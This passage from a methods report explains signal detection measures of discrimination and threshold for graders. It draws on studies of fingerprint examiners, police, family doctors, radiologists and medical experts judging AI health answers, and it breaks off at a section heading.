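This is about 1.3 in each of the first three rows. A study that records only verdicts can't make this adjustment, so a small difference in d′ between groups with very different thresholds is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

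### A test of the measures on fingerprint examiners

Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, compared several measures on the same set of real judgements. They matched each of 44 fingerprint examiners with a novice of similar age, gender and education, and showed both the same 24 difficult pairs of prints. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure the prints came from different fingers) to 12 (sure they came from the same finger), and a rating of 7 or more counted as "same".

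The last two columns below are calculated from the counts, with a correct "same" treated as a hit. A positive c therefore means reluctance to say "same".

| Group | "Same" on matching pairs | "Same" on non-matching pairs | Proportion correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 396 of 515 (77%) | 64 of 541 (12%) | 83% | 1.92 | +0.22 |
| Novices | 362 of 515 (70%) | 282 of 541 (52%) | 59% | 0.48 | −0.29 |

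The examiners seem only slightly better than untrained people on the matching pairs. Most of their advantage is on the non-matching pairs, where the untrained people wrongly said "same" about half the time.

Robson and colleagues then simulated the experiment 100 times under each of several altered conditions, drawing new ratings from distributions based on the real ones. They calculated proportion correct, d′, the AUC and A′, which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point by averaging the largest and smallest areas that a curve through that point could plausibly have.

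Robson and colleagues moved the examiners' average ratings up or down in half-point steps to change their response bias. The examiners beat the novices on every measure at every step, and the gaps in d′ and A′ changed least. Proportion correct slightly understated the gap when the examiners leaned strongly towards one verdict. The examiners' AUC rose a little as they became more reluctant to say "same". A pure change of threshold can't cause this, because it doesn't change the order of the ratings. Changing the average on a scale with fixed ends probably altered the shape of the distributions as well. Robson and colleagues warn that their shifts may have been too mild, and the gap between the groups too large, to reveal much distortion.

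Changing the prevalence, meaning the share of matching pairs, had a larger effect. As that share rose from 3 in 24 to 21 in 24, the examiners' lead over the novices in proportion correct shrank. The rates in the table imply that it fell from 36 percentage points (87% against 51%) to 11 (78% against 67%). The averages for d′, A′ and the AUC changed little, although they became less stable when one kind of pair was rare.

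Discrimination is also harder to estimate when graders can answer "unsure". Robson and colleagues recoded the examiners' ratings of 6 and 7 as inconclusive, which affected 147 of the 1,056 judgements. Leaving those out raises the examiners' d′ from 1.92 to 2.18, although their ability hasn't changed. Counting each one as half right lowers d′, because examiners do better than chance even when they are unsure.

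In an earlier study of handwriting, professional examiners were correct on 73% of samples and undecided on 23%, while novices were correct on 80% and undecided on 8%. The professionals made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so readers can't tell which group was better. Robson and colleagues recommend that researchers make everyone choose a verdict and ask separately whether the evidence was sufficient for one.

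The guide also shows that a few odd items can distort results. Robson and colleagues simulated testing the same people twice, with no change in ability, and put four very easy items in the second test only. Most simulations showed a significant "improvement" until the tests had 96 items, or 192 when the measure was the AUC.

### Estimating many graders at once

The fingerprint table pools everyone's judgements, which gives large counts but can distort d′. Suppose two graders each have a d′ of 2.0. The lenient one catches 50% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, and the sceptical one catches 98% and rejects 50%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. Estimating each grader separately avoids this problem but brings back the wide intervals of a 20-answer test.

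A hierarchical model is a compromise between these approaches. It gives each grader g a separate d′ and c, and gives each answer i a value u for how much worse it looks than is typical of its kind:

chance that g rejects i = Φ(d′ₓ − c + u), where d′ₓ is +d′/2 for a wrong answer and −d′/2 for a right one.

The model treats the graders' values as draws from a bell curve for their group, and estimates the curve's mean and spread together with the values for graders and answers. In a Bayesian version, researchers start with a prior, a distribution of values they consider plausible before seeing the data. They combine it with the verdicts to get a range of likely values for each grader, answer and group.

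The model pulls extreme scores towards the group average, since a very high score on a short test is often partly luck. If the group has a mean d′ of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate for a grader who scored 1.52 on 20 answers of each kind falls to about 1.16, and its standard error falls from 0.44 to about 0.25. Zero counts need no special correction because the prior and the group average already rule out infinite values. Experts and laypeople need separate group averages, or the model will pull the two groups towards each other and understate the difference. Researchers with little data should try several priors to see whether the conclusion changes.

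Giving each answer its own value keeps the estimates from looking more precise than they are. If 40 graders judge the same 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, the study has 1,600 verdicts but still only 20 wrong answers. If u has a standard deviation of 0.5, the choice of answers alone gives the average d′ a standard error of about 0.16, however many people take part. Comparing experts and laypeople on the same answers cancels the part of this error that affects both groups equally, but not the part that comes from happening to choose mistakes that experts are better able to spot, such as a wrong drug dose that only a physician would notice. To allow for this, a model needs separate answer values for each group.

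### Graders without an answer key

Sometimes there are no reliable reference labels, as with patient records where several observers may disagree and nobody knows the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in this situation from the pattern of agreement alone.

With three graders, each answer gets one of eight patterns of acceptance and rejection. The frequencies of these patterns sum to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: three catch rates, three false rejection rates and the share of wrong answers. If the graders make their mistakes independently, the frequencies are generally enough to work out the unknowns. Researchers must also assume that graders do better than chance, because the model would fit equally well if every "right" and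 "wrong" were swapped.

The calculation alternates between two steps, which Toloka describes in the documentation for its version of the method. The program uses provisional error rates for the graders to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Researchers can convert the final rates into d′ and c with the standard formulas.

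*The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) combined this idea with signal detection theory. Its model gives each annotator a skill level and a threshold, and lets some images be harder than others. It also places priors on all of these quantities, including a cautious one on annotators' skill. On 200 photographs of two similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, the model identified the birds better than either a majority vote or the Dawid–Skene method. In simulations where annotators' thresholds varied widely, a rival model that allowed for skill but not for thresholds did worse than a majority vote.

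None of these methods can detect a mistake that all the graders share. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and 10 of those rest on a misconception common to every expert. Each expert accepts those 10, rejects 32 of the other 40 wrong answers, and rejects 5 of the 50 right ones. The true catch rate is 64%, the false rejection rate is 10% and d′ is 1.64. But the model will classify the 10 shared mistakes as right answers, because every expert accepts them. It will then estimate a catch rate of 80%, a false rejection rate of 8% and a d′ of 2.22. Adding more experts with the same misconception would reduce the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them.

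Medical researchers have measured this problem because they often compare diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independent errors typically overestimated the catch rates of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by nearly 40. The standard checks of fit picked the right pair of tests only 10–12% of the time and wrongly picked the two unrelated tests 50–65% of the time.

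Adding shared errors to the model helps only up to a point, because four graders supply only 15 independent frequencies. The basic model has 9 unknowns, and a separate term for each of the six pairs, for right and for wrong answers, would raise that to 21. The data would then contain too little information for a unique estimate, a problem that Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) also describe in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. In a simulation, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got much better estimates when they specified which tests shared errors. When they didn't, the model worked for simple patterns of shared error but often failed to converge on an answer for complex ones.

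AI judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. More accurate judges weren't more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

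Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find shared mistakes. If researchers can't get trusted labels, a model of agreement may still be better than treating one fallible grader's judgments as correct. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reached this conclusion for medical tests, even when the model wrongly assumed that errors were independent.

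### Separating skill from preference among radiologists

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used a different kind of evidence in a 2022 study of radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospitals know how many patients each radiologist diagnoses, and they can learn of many missed cases when patients return ill. They rarely learn which diagnoses were false alarms, because a patient who recovers after treatment may never have had pneumonia.

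Radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also tended to miss more cases. If all radiologists were equally skilled, they would share one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. The researchers' explanation in Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* is that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia a very serious error, so those with less skill diagnose more patients to be safe, but still miss more cases.

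The same thing could happen with two people who grade AI answers. Suppose each grades 1,000 answers drawn at random from a pool in which 15% are wrong, and both think that accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. Grader A has a d′ of 2.0 and grader B a d′ of 1.0. If each uses the best threshold for their ability, A rejects 337 answers and misses 15 errors, while B rejects 577 and misses 21. The two graders have the same preferences, so B's lower threshold reflects weaker discrimination.

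The numbers of rejections and misses are enough to rank the two graders. If a pile contains W wrong answers, the grader has caught W minus the number missed, and every other rejection is false. A therefore has 352 − W false rejections, and B has 598 − W. Whatever W is, B has missed more errors and rejected more right answers, so A discriminates better. Researchers need an estimate of W to calculate the actual rates, and from them d′ and c. To estimate skill and preference separately, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu also needed assumptions about how radiologists form and act on their impressions.

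The ranking depends on W being the same for every radiologist, so cases must be assigned more or less at random. If B's pile had contained 500 wrong answers and A's only 150, B would have caught 96% of the wrong answers and falsely rejected 20% of the right ones, compared with 90% and 24% for A. B would then be the better grader. Hospitals that send difficult patients to their best radiologists would cause this kind of error. Missed cases must also be equally likely to be discovered no matter who read the X-ray.

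### What a grading study should publish

A reader can calculate d′ and c from four numbers: how many wrong answers the graders saw, how many of those they rejected, and the same two figures for right answers. Percentages are enough for the estimates, but calculating their uncertainty and correcting for zeros require counts. Since pooled counts can understate d′, a study should give the four numbers for each grader as well as for each group.

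Some studies omit the false rejection rate but report enough to recover it. If 20% of the answers are wrong, the catch rate is 50% and 74% of all verdicts are correct, then correct rejections make up 10% of all verdicts. The other 64% must be correct acceptances. Since 80% of the answers are right, the grader accepted 64/80, or 80%, of them, which gives a false rejection rate of 20%.

If graders used a rating scale, the study should show how many right and wrong answers received each rating, so readers can draw the ROC curve and check the slope. It should report "unsure" responses separately and state which verdict counts as a hit. Robson and colleagues also want researchers to say whether they pooled participants, how they corrected extreme values and how they calculated the AUC, and preferably to make those choices before seeing the results.

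The most useful thing to publish is an anonymous file with one row per verdict and columns for the grader's code, the answer's code, the reference label and the rating. Other researchers can then fit a hierarchical model, look for answers that every grader misjudged, or recalculate the results after someone corrects a label.

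## What expertise changes in lie detection, fingerprint matching and medical screening

Psychologists measured discrimination and threshold in other professions long before anyone graded AI answers. Police officers judge whether suspects are lying, fingerprint examiners judge whether two prints came from the same finger, and doctors judge whether a patient might have cancer. Researchers have compared these professionals with untrained people or less experienced colleagues on cases with a known answer. Expertise greatly improves discrimination (d′) in fingerprint matching but hardly improves it in lie detection. It moves the threshold (c) in both.

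In these fields, the equivalent of a wrong answer is a lie, a false confession, a pair of prints from different fingers, or a patient who needs a specialist. Rejecting means disbelieving the statement, declaring that the prints don't match, or referring the patient.

### Police officers judging suspects

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and 40 college students videos of men denying a crime. Twenty of the students had first taken training in spotting deception. Each participant watched eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent. The investigators knew only that between a quarter and three quarters of the men were lying.

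The investigators were no better than the students at telling liars from truthful suspects, though they were more confident. Training and experience made participants more likely to answer "deceit". Meissner and Kassin found the same pattern when they reviewed earlier research, although they had only four comparisons on experience and two on training.

However, each person judged only eight suspects, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in skill. By the standard approximation for the variance of d′, a comparison of 44 investigators with 20 untrained students has an 80% chance of detecting a gap in d′ only if the gap is about 0.7 or more.

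A later study found no sign of such a gain. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing to the crimes they were imprisoned for. Each inmate also invented a confession to another inmate's crime after hearing a one- or two-sentence description of it. The final tape included ten men, five confessing truthfully and five falsely. The judges were 61 students and 57 investigators with an average of 11 years in law enforcement, and about half of each group heard the confessions without seeing them.

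Confessions can show whether police distrust suspects' statements or presume guilt. Both tendencies lead to the same verdict when a suspect denies a crime, but to opposite verdicts when a suspect confesses. The police believed 67% of the false confessions, compared with 46% for the students, while both groups believed about 63% of the true ones. The police therefore leaned towards presuming guilt rather than distrusting statements in general.

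These averages give a d′ of 0.43 for the students and −0.09 for the police, so the students were slightly able to tell true confessions from false ones and the police were not. The police also had a higher c (+0.40 compared with +0.12), meaning they needed more evidence before they would reject a confession. Investigators with more years of service discriminated worse and were more inclined to judge suspects guilty. Those with special training in interviewing were also more inclined to judge suspects guilty, but their discrimination did not differ reliably from that of the other investigators.

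The officers' tendency to believe confessions may be sensible at work. Most real confessions are probably true, and an officer who expects this should be slow to disbelieve one. But half of the confessions in the video were false, so the officers' usual threshold was a poor fit. To test whether this mismatch explained the poor results, Kassin and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they told 20 new investigators and 21 new students that half of the confessions were false before showing them the video.

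The table compares these groups with the participants in the first experiment who watched the video. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

| Group | False confessions disbelieved | True confessions disbelieved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, not told the share | 50% | 44% | 0.14 | +0.08 |
| Police, not told the share | 26% | 42% | −0.43 | +0.42 |
| Students, told half were false | 54% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
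| Police, told half were false | 47% | 50% | −0.08 | +0.04 |

The extra sentence isolates the threshold because it applies equally to all ten confessions. It works as a rough quota, since a viewer who takes it literally will disbelieve five of them, but it contains no information about which five. Someone who found the third confession more convincing than the seventh has no reason to change that order, and d′ depends only on how well the order separates true confessions from false ones.

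The police bias disappeared. Investigators judged 51.5% of the confessions true, down from 65.4% in the first experiment, and students judged 49.5% true. But police accuracy was still 48.5%, no better than guessing, and the investigators were still more confident than the students. If people can't tell true from false at all, moving their threshold on a balanced test reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other by the same amount.

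Investigators who watched the video were 42.1% accurate in the first experiment, so their accuracy rose slightly in the second, and their d′ moved from well below zero to near zero. A change of threshold alone wouldn't change d′. Chance is the most likely reason, since there were only 20 investigators judging ten confessions each, and the analysis that combined the two experiments found no reliable effect of the instruction on accuracy.

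### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners have a skill that untrained people lack. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) tested 37 qualified examiners from five Australian police organisations and 37 undergraduates. Each participant compared 36 simulated crime-scene prints with 36 full prints. Twelve pairs came from the same finger, and twelve were random mismatches. For the other twelve, the researchers searched a national database for the most similar print from another person.

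The examiners wrongly declared a match on 3 of the 444 similar but non-matching pairs they saw, or 0.68%, while the students did so on 55%. On matching pairs, the examiners wrongly said "no match" 7.9% of the time. The article shows the students' error rate on matching pairs only in a graph, but the reported test statistics imply that it was between about 18% and 26%.

| Group | Similar non-matches rejected | True matches rejected | d′ | c |
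|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 99.3% | 7.9% | 3.88 | −0.53 |
| Students | 44.8% | 18–26% | 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.4 to +0.5 |

The examiners' d′ was more than 3 points higher than the students', and they were sceptical of matches where the students were lenient. Three errors are too few to estimate the examiners' d′ precisely, but even if their true rate of false matches were 2%, their d′ would be about 3.5. The gap between the groups depends on the material. It was smaller in the earlier table of results from Robson and colleagues, who chose pairs that were very hard to tell apart.

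Other studies have found the same combination of skill and caution. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014) describe a study in which 169 fingerprint examiners called 7.5% of matching pairs non-matches but only 0.1% of non-matching pairs matches. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a study of what examiners fail to notice, experts made no false matches and missed 14.2% of true matches. Novices had a false-match rate of 24.6% and missed 34.2% of true matches.

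The experts in the gorilla study took about twice as long on the one trial for which the researchers compared times, but experts can also do better without extra time. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) found that experts still outperformed novices when a pair of prints appeared for only two seconds. Experts also did better when the researchers added so much visual noise to the prints that the experts themselves doubted they could make an identification. They were right on 87% of the noisy pairs, compared with 72% for novices. Most of the experts' advantage in these experiments was on similar prints from different fingers, which novices tend to mistake for matches.

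Fingerprint examiners seem to raise their threshold for declaring a match before their discrimination improves. In *Human Matching Performance of Genuine Crime Scene Latent Fingerprints*, Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy (2014) compared two groups of trainees with novices and qualified experts. New trainees, who had taken a five-week course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matches from similar non-matches, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience did about as well as qualified experts with an average of 17.5 years.

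Anyone who tested only new trainees on non-matching prints would therefore have wrongly concluded that a short course teaches people to recognise them. The trainee groups had only nine and eight people, and the researchers compared different people at each stage instead of following the same ones. Weak trainees may have left before their third year, which would make training look more effective than it was.

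Short courses can improve skill if they teach the right thing. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* found that the training made both groups more accurate and participants slightly more cautious. The examiners became more cautious even after a general course that wasn't about fingerprints, which suggests that almost any training can remind professionals to be careful.

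### Family doctors and cancer referrals

In medicine, researchers have mostly compared doctors with other doctors, so their results show what more experience does for people who are already qualified. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, asked 216 family doctors in England to read 44 short descriptions of patients who might have lung cancer and decide whether to refer each one urgently to a specialist. The researchers estimated each patient's risk from age, smoking and symptoms, and by those estimates half of the patients needed an urgent referral under national guidelines.

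The doctors referred 46% of the patients who needed it and 23% of those who didn't. Their average d′ was 0.77, about the same as the layperson's in the opening example. Their average c was +0.50, which means they were reluctant to refer. The table gives the results by experience.

| Years in general practice | Patients needing referral who got it | Other patients referred | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
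| 0–6 | 50% | 24% | 0.83 | +0.41 |
| 7–10 | 49% | 25% | 0.77 | +0.43 |
| 11–17 | 48% | 21% | 0.83 | +0.51 |
| 18–36 | 38% | 21% | 0.66 | +0.67 |

The longest-serving doctors discriminated worse than the newest ones. They also had a higher threshold (c), but that could be chance, since experience had no significant effect on c. Neither result is strong evidence, because the reference label was a calculated risk rather than a diagnosis, and an experienced doctor who weighed the symptoms differently from the guideline was counted as wrong. In *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020) gave 252 doctors 48 descriptions of possible bowel cancer and found no detectable effect of experience on discrimination (d′) or c.

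Because 165 doctors took part in both studies, the second could also test whether c and d′ depend on the doctor or on the disease. Doctors who referred readily for lung cancer tended to refer readily for bowel cancer, with a correlation of 0.39 in c, but the correlation in d′ was only 0.01. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that knowledge of symptoms is specific to each cancer. A simpler possibility is that the d′ scores are almost entirely noise. With 22 patients of each kind, chance alone would give the doctors' d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.40, and the actual figure in the lung study was 0.36. Doctors may therefore differ much less in skill than the range from −0.28 to 1.91 suggests. The spread in c was 0.75, far more than the roughly 0.20 that chance would produce.

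Managers can easily mistake this difference in threshold for a difference in skill. The health service publishes the share of each practice's urgent referrals that turn out to be cancer, and some researchers had treated a high share, combined with few missed cancers, as a sign of good practice. In both studies, doctors from practices with a high share were no better at choosing whom to refer, and they had fewer false alarms because they were more reluctant to refer and so sent fewer people.

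### Radiologists reading mammograms

In the largest study of experience, Barlow, Chi, Carney and colleagues (2004) linked 469,512 screening mammograms, read by 124 American radiologists, to records of who developed breast cancer within a year. Radiologists with more years of experience caught a smaller share of the cancers but raised fewer false alarms. Those who read more mammograms each year caught a larger share and raised more false alarms.

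In an ROC analysis that allowed for the threshold for calling a mammogram positive, radiologists' accuracy had no significant link to years of experience (P = 0.34) or to the number of mammograms read (P = 0.94). The official summary, *Radiologists with more experience reading mammograms aren't necessarily more accurate*, therefore says that requiring radiologists to read more images is unlikely to improve their accuracy. If the researchers had counted only the cancers caught, they might have concluded that radiologists get worse with age and better with practice.

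These radiologists had all finished their training, so the study can't show that training is useless. People with much less training do seem to discriminate poorly. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, 15 Mexican radiographers, the technicians who take the images, learned to read mammograms for six months and then took a difficult test. Their median detection rate was 73%, about the same as that of American radiologists who had taken the test, but their median false-alarm rate was higher, at 49.5%. Those medians correspond to a d′ of only 0.63.

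A smaller study suggests that regular practice helps too. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 28 radiologists the same 200 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers, and the seven who didn't caught 84%. But the routine readers raised false alarms on 34% of the healthy women, and the others on 44%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.45 for the routine readers and 1.15 for the rest, a difference in skill that the catch rates alone would have hidden.

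### Why some professions learn to discriminate

Experts first need good cues to learn from. Two prints of the same finger share details that prints of different fingers don't, and an examiner can learn to see them. Liars have no equivalent mark. Police manuals recommend watching for averted eyes, slouching and fidgeting, but research has found that these signs don't reveal lies. Kassin and colleagues found that students and police both judged confessions more accurately from sound alone than from video. Students were right on 64% of confessions with sound alone and 53% with video, and police on 55% and 42%. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong, in which training people to use the kind of cues in the manuals made them less accurate and more confident.

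The cues doctors use are informative but weak. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that only 2.9% of patients with rectal bleeding, a classic warning sign, have bowel cancer. Experience cannot help a doctor separate patients whose symptoms are the same. For comparison, Kostopoulou and colleagues cite d′ values of up to 2.9 for radiologists reading CT scans, where the image contains much more information.

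People also need to find out when they were wrong. Thompson and Tangen note that experts can learn to categorise things quickly and intuitively as long as they get feedback and the environment is regular enough. Fingerprint trainees can practise on pairs of prints whose source is known, which are easy to make. An investigator who wrongly believes a confession may never find out, because a confession tends to outweigh other evidence, including evidence of innocence. Radiologists get feedback slowly. In the American data, about 5 mammograms in 1,000 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, so someone who reads 1,000 mammograms a year has about five chances in that year to learn what a cancer looks like.

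The direct evidence that feedback helps is weaker than the theory. In the 200-mammogram study, Molins and colleagues found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.86 for radiologists who received feedback on their work and 0.81 for those who didn't. The differences in cancers caught and false alarms could have been due to chance, and clinics that give feedback may be better in other ways.

In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists took a training test with immediate feedback and then a second test. In the second test, they caught more cancers and marked the lesions' locations more accurately. But they recalled more healthy women, and the ordinary area under the ROC curve fell by about 5%. The two tests used different images, which may explain some of these changes. The radiologists may also have learned mainly to be more suspicious.

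The consequences of mistakes influence the threshold more than they influence discrimination. A false match can send an innocent person to prison, so examiners have good reason to prefer missing a true match. Family doctors were much readier to refer patients for bowel cancer than for lung cancer (c = −0.29 compared with +0.50), although the lung patients who needed referral had higher risks on average. d′ was almost the same for both cancers. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that doctors see more to gain from finding bowel cancer because it is more treatable, but they didn't test this.

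Policy also affects how many women are called back after a mammogram. According to *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, the share called back after a first mammogram ranges from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States, and many programmes set targets for it.

Differences in recall rates don't always come from the threshold, though. *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* compared 16 British and 16 American radiologists. On average, the British readers correctly recalled 97.1% of the women who needed it and wrongly recalled 11.1% of the rest, compared with 92.9% and 20% for the Americans. The paper attributed the Americans' extra recalls to their everyday criteria, but these averages give the two groups almost the same threshold (c), −0.34 for the British and −0.31 for the Americans. Their d′ differed more, at 3.1 and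 2.3, which suggests that the Americans were less able to tell which women needed recall. The Americans were using monitors with about half the usual resolution, so poorer images may have caused many of their false alarms.

### Which conditions hold for graders of AI answers

These studies tested other tasks, so applying their results to people who grade AI answers is an inference. Which study is the closest parallel depends on what the grader knows. A pharmacist who sees a wrong dose in an AI answer and knows the right one has a reliable cue, as a fingerprint examiner does. A physician who judges an unfamiliar claim by whether it sounds like a competent colleague is more like a police officer watching for averted eyes. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so polish is probably a poor cue, however confident the expert is. Expertise should therefore raise d′ most on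 errors that experts can check against what they already know, and least on errors that anyone would have to look up.

Graders will often get no feedback, so one who accepts a subtly wrong answer may never find out. Feedback is easier to get in software and mathematics, where a programmer can run the code and a proof checker can test a proof. Physicians learn about human illness from their patients, but AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would. Graders also work in a less regular environment than fingerprint examiners do. Developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may not make the typical errors that a grader has learned to spot.

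Expertise is likely to change graders' threshold for rejecting answers even where it doesn't change how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Experts who are held responsible for missed errors in their own work have reason to be sceptical, and a short course on the dangers of AI could affect graders as five weeks of training affected the fingerprint examiners. The direction of the change isn't certain and may depend on the answer. Police officers disbelieved denials and believed confessions because both judgements fitted what they expected, and expert graders may likewise be strict with answers that contradict their profession's habits and lenient with those that repeat them.

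Developers could supply the missing feedback by mixing answers with known labels into the work and telling graders the correct label after each verdict. They would need to include both right and wrong answers and report false rejections as promptly as missed errors, because graders who hear only about missed errors can avoid criticism by rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong.

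## Whether experts tell right AI answers from wrong ones better

Researchers have also tested experts on AI output, or on advice labelled as coming from AI. When experts and less expert people judged the same material, the experts usually discriminated better, rejecting more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. The evidence about their acceptance thresholds is weaker. The widely reported result that physicians resist wrong AI advice that misleads laypeople is poor evidence of better discrimination, because the two groups did different tasks.

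### Medical graduates and laypeople on health answers

*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. It used 2,077 health questions from three public collections. HealthQA contains questions medical experts wrote about articles on a health website, MedicationQA contains consumers' questions about drugs, and LiveQA contains longer questions the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each question had one answer, and about 74% of the answers were wrong.

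Thirty people with at least an undergraduate degree in medicine or health judged a sample of 500 answers, and so did 30 laypeople. Both groups came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, and each answer got judgments from three people in each group.

Agarwal and colleagues report macro-recall, also called balanced accuracy. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate.

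| Question set | Macro-recall, experts | Macro-recall, laypeople | J, experts | J, laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| MedicationQA | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LiveQA | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The experts tell right answers from wrong ones better on all three sets. Their lead on LiveQA could easily be chance, since a proportional sample would include only about 59 LiveQA answers, but their leads on the other two sets are probably too large to be chance.

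J doesn't determine the threshold, because many pairs of rates have the same difference. The experts' J of 0.46 on MedicationQA would fit graders who caught 73% of the wrong answers and rejected 27% of the right ones (c = 0). It would also fit lenient graders with rates of 52% and 6% (c = +0.75), or sceptical ones with rates of 94% and 48% (c = −0.75). We would need to know how many right and how many wrong answers each group rejected to tell which of these is correct.

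The reported accuracy offers a further clue, because

accuracy − macro-recall = (share of wrong answers − ½) × (catch rate − share of right answers accepted).

When most answers are wrong, a grader whose accuracy is below their macro-recall must be lenient. This was true of both groups on HealthQA, where accuracy was 0.81 for the experts and 0.67 for the laypeople, in each case below the group's macro-recall. If the sample had the same share of wrong HealthQA answers as the full collection, about 75%, the experts would have caught 78% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones, while the laypeople would have caught 59% and rejected 9%. The experts would then be both better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of 2.1 compared with 1.6) and less lenient (c of +0.26 compared with +0.56).

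The same method fails a check on MedicationQA. It gives the experts rates of 73% and 27%, which imply a macro-precision of 0.69, but the reported value is 0.78. Macro-precision is the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct, averaged with the same share for "right" verdicts. The sample may have had a different share of wrong answers, or the scores may be averages over batches. In either case, the thresholds remain unknown.

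A difference in threshold alone still probably doesn't explain the experts' lead on MedicationQA. Laypeople with the experts' discrimination would have a J of 0.22 only if they caught 25% of the wrong answers or rejected 75% of the right ones. With 74% of the answers wrong, their accuracy would be about 43% in the first case and 79% in the second, but it was 58%. The argument is weaker for HealthQA, where laypeople who discriminated as well as the experts but were very lenient would have been about 64% accurate, close to the actual 67%.

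### Who checked the labels and who wrote the errors

The reference labels may also favour the experts. Agarwal and colleagues describe 30 medical experts who confirmed that the wrong answers were wrong, and 30 medical experts who took the test. These seem to be the same people, because the paper reports the same recruitment, number of answers and batches for both groups. If their verdicts influenced the labels, the study scored the experts partly against their own opinions.

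The published figures don't settle whether experts tell right AI answers from wrong ones better. Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts' judgements agreed almost perfectly with the intended labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. But the experts' accuracy on the test averaged about 76% over the three sets, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5 at most. The two figures therefore can't both describe the same judgements and labels.

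Agarwal and colleagues produced all the wrong answers deliberately. They gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, each question with its correct answer and told it to write something plausible but incorrect. They asked for three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers: answers that contradict an established fact, answers that contradict themselves and answers that miss the question. One answer attributed pneumonia to cold air and dairy products. Another was supposed to explain what hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, but only warned the reader to be careful.

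An attentive layperson can notice a contradiction or an evasion, so medical knowledge should help most with factual errors. We can't check this because the results are broken down by kind of error only for AI models, not for people. Newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot than the errors GPT-3.5 was asked to produce. The experts said they looked answers up on medical websites as well as using their own knowledge, so some of their advantage may come from knowing where to look, which a layperson could learn without a medical degree.

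Agarwal and colleagues also used AI models as graders and concluded that the models did no better than laypeople, but the result depends on the measure. On MedicationQA, GPT-4 scored slightly lower than the laypeople on macro-F1 (0.55 compared with 0.57) but higher on J (0.28 and 0.22).

Giving GPT-4 the experts' reasons for their verdicts greatly changed its threshold for rejecting answers. On HealthQA, its accuracy rose from 57% to 81%, but J fell from 0.34 to 0.26. Assuming 75% of the answers were wrong, GPT-4 caught 47% of the wrong answers and rejected 13% of the right ones without the reasons, and caught 99% and rejected 73% with them. On the same assumption, a grader who rejected every answer would have had an accuracy of 75%. On MedicationQA, the reasons raised J from 0.28 to 0.42, so there they may also have helped GPT-4 tell right answers from wrong ones.

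### Teachers checking an AI judge

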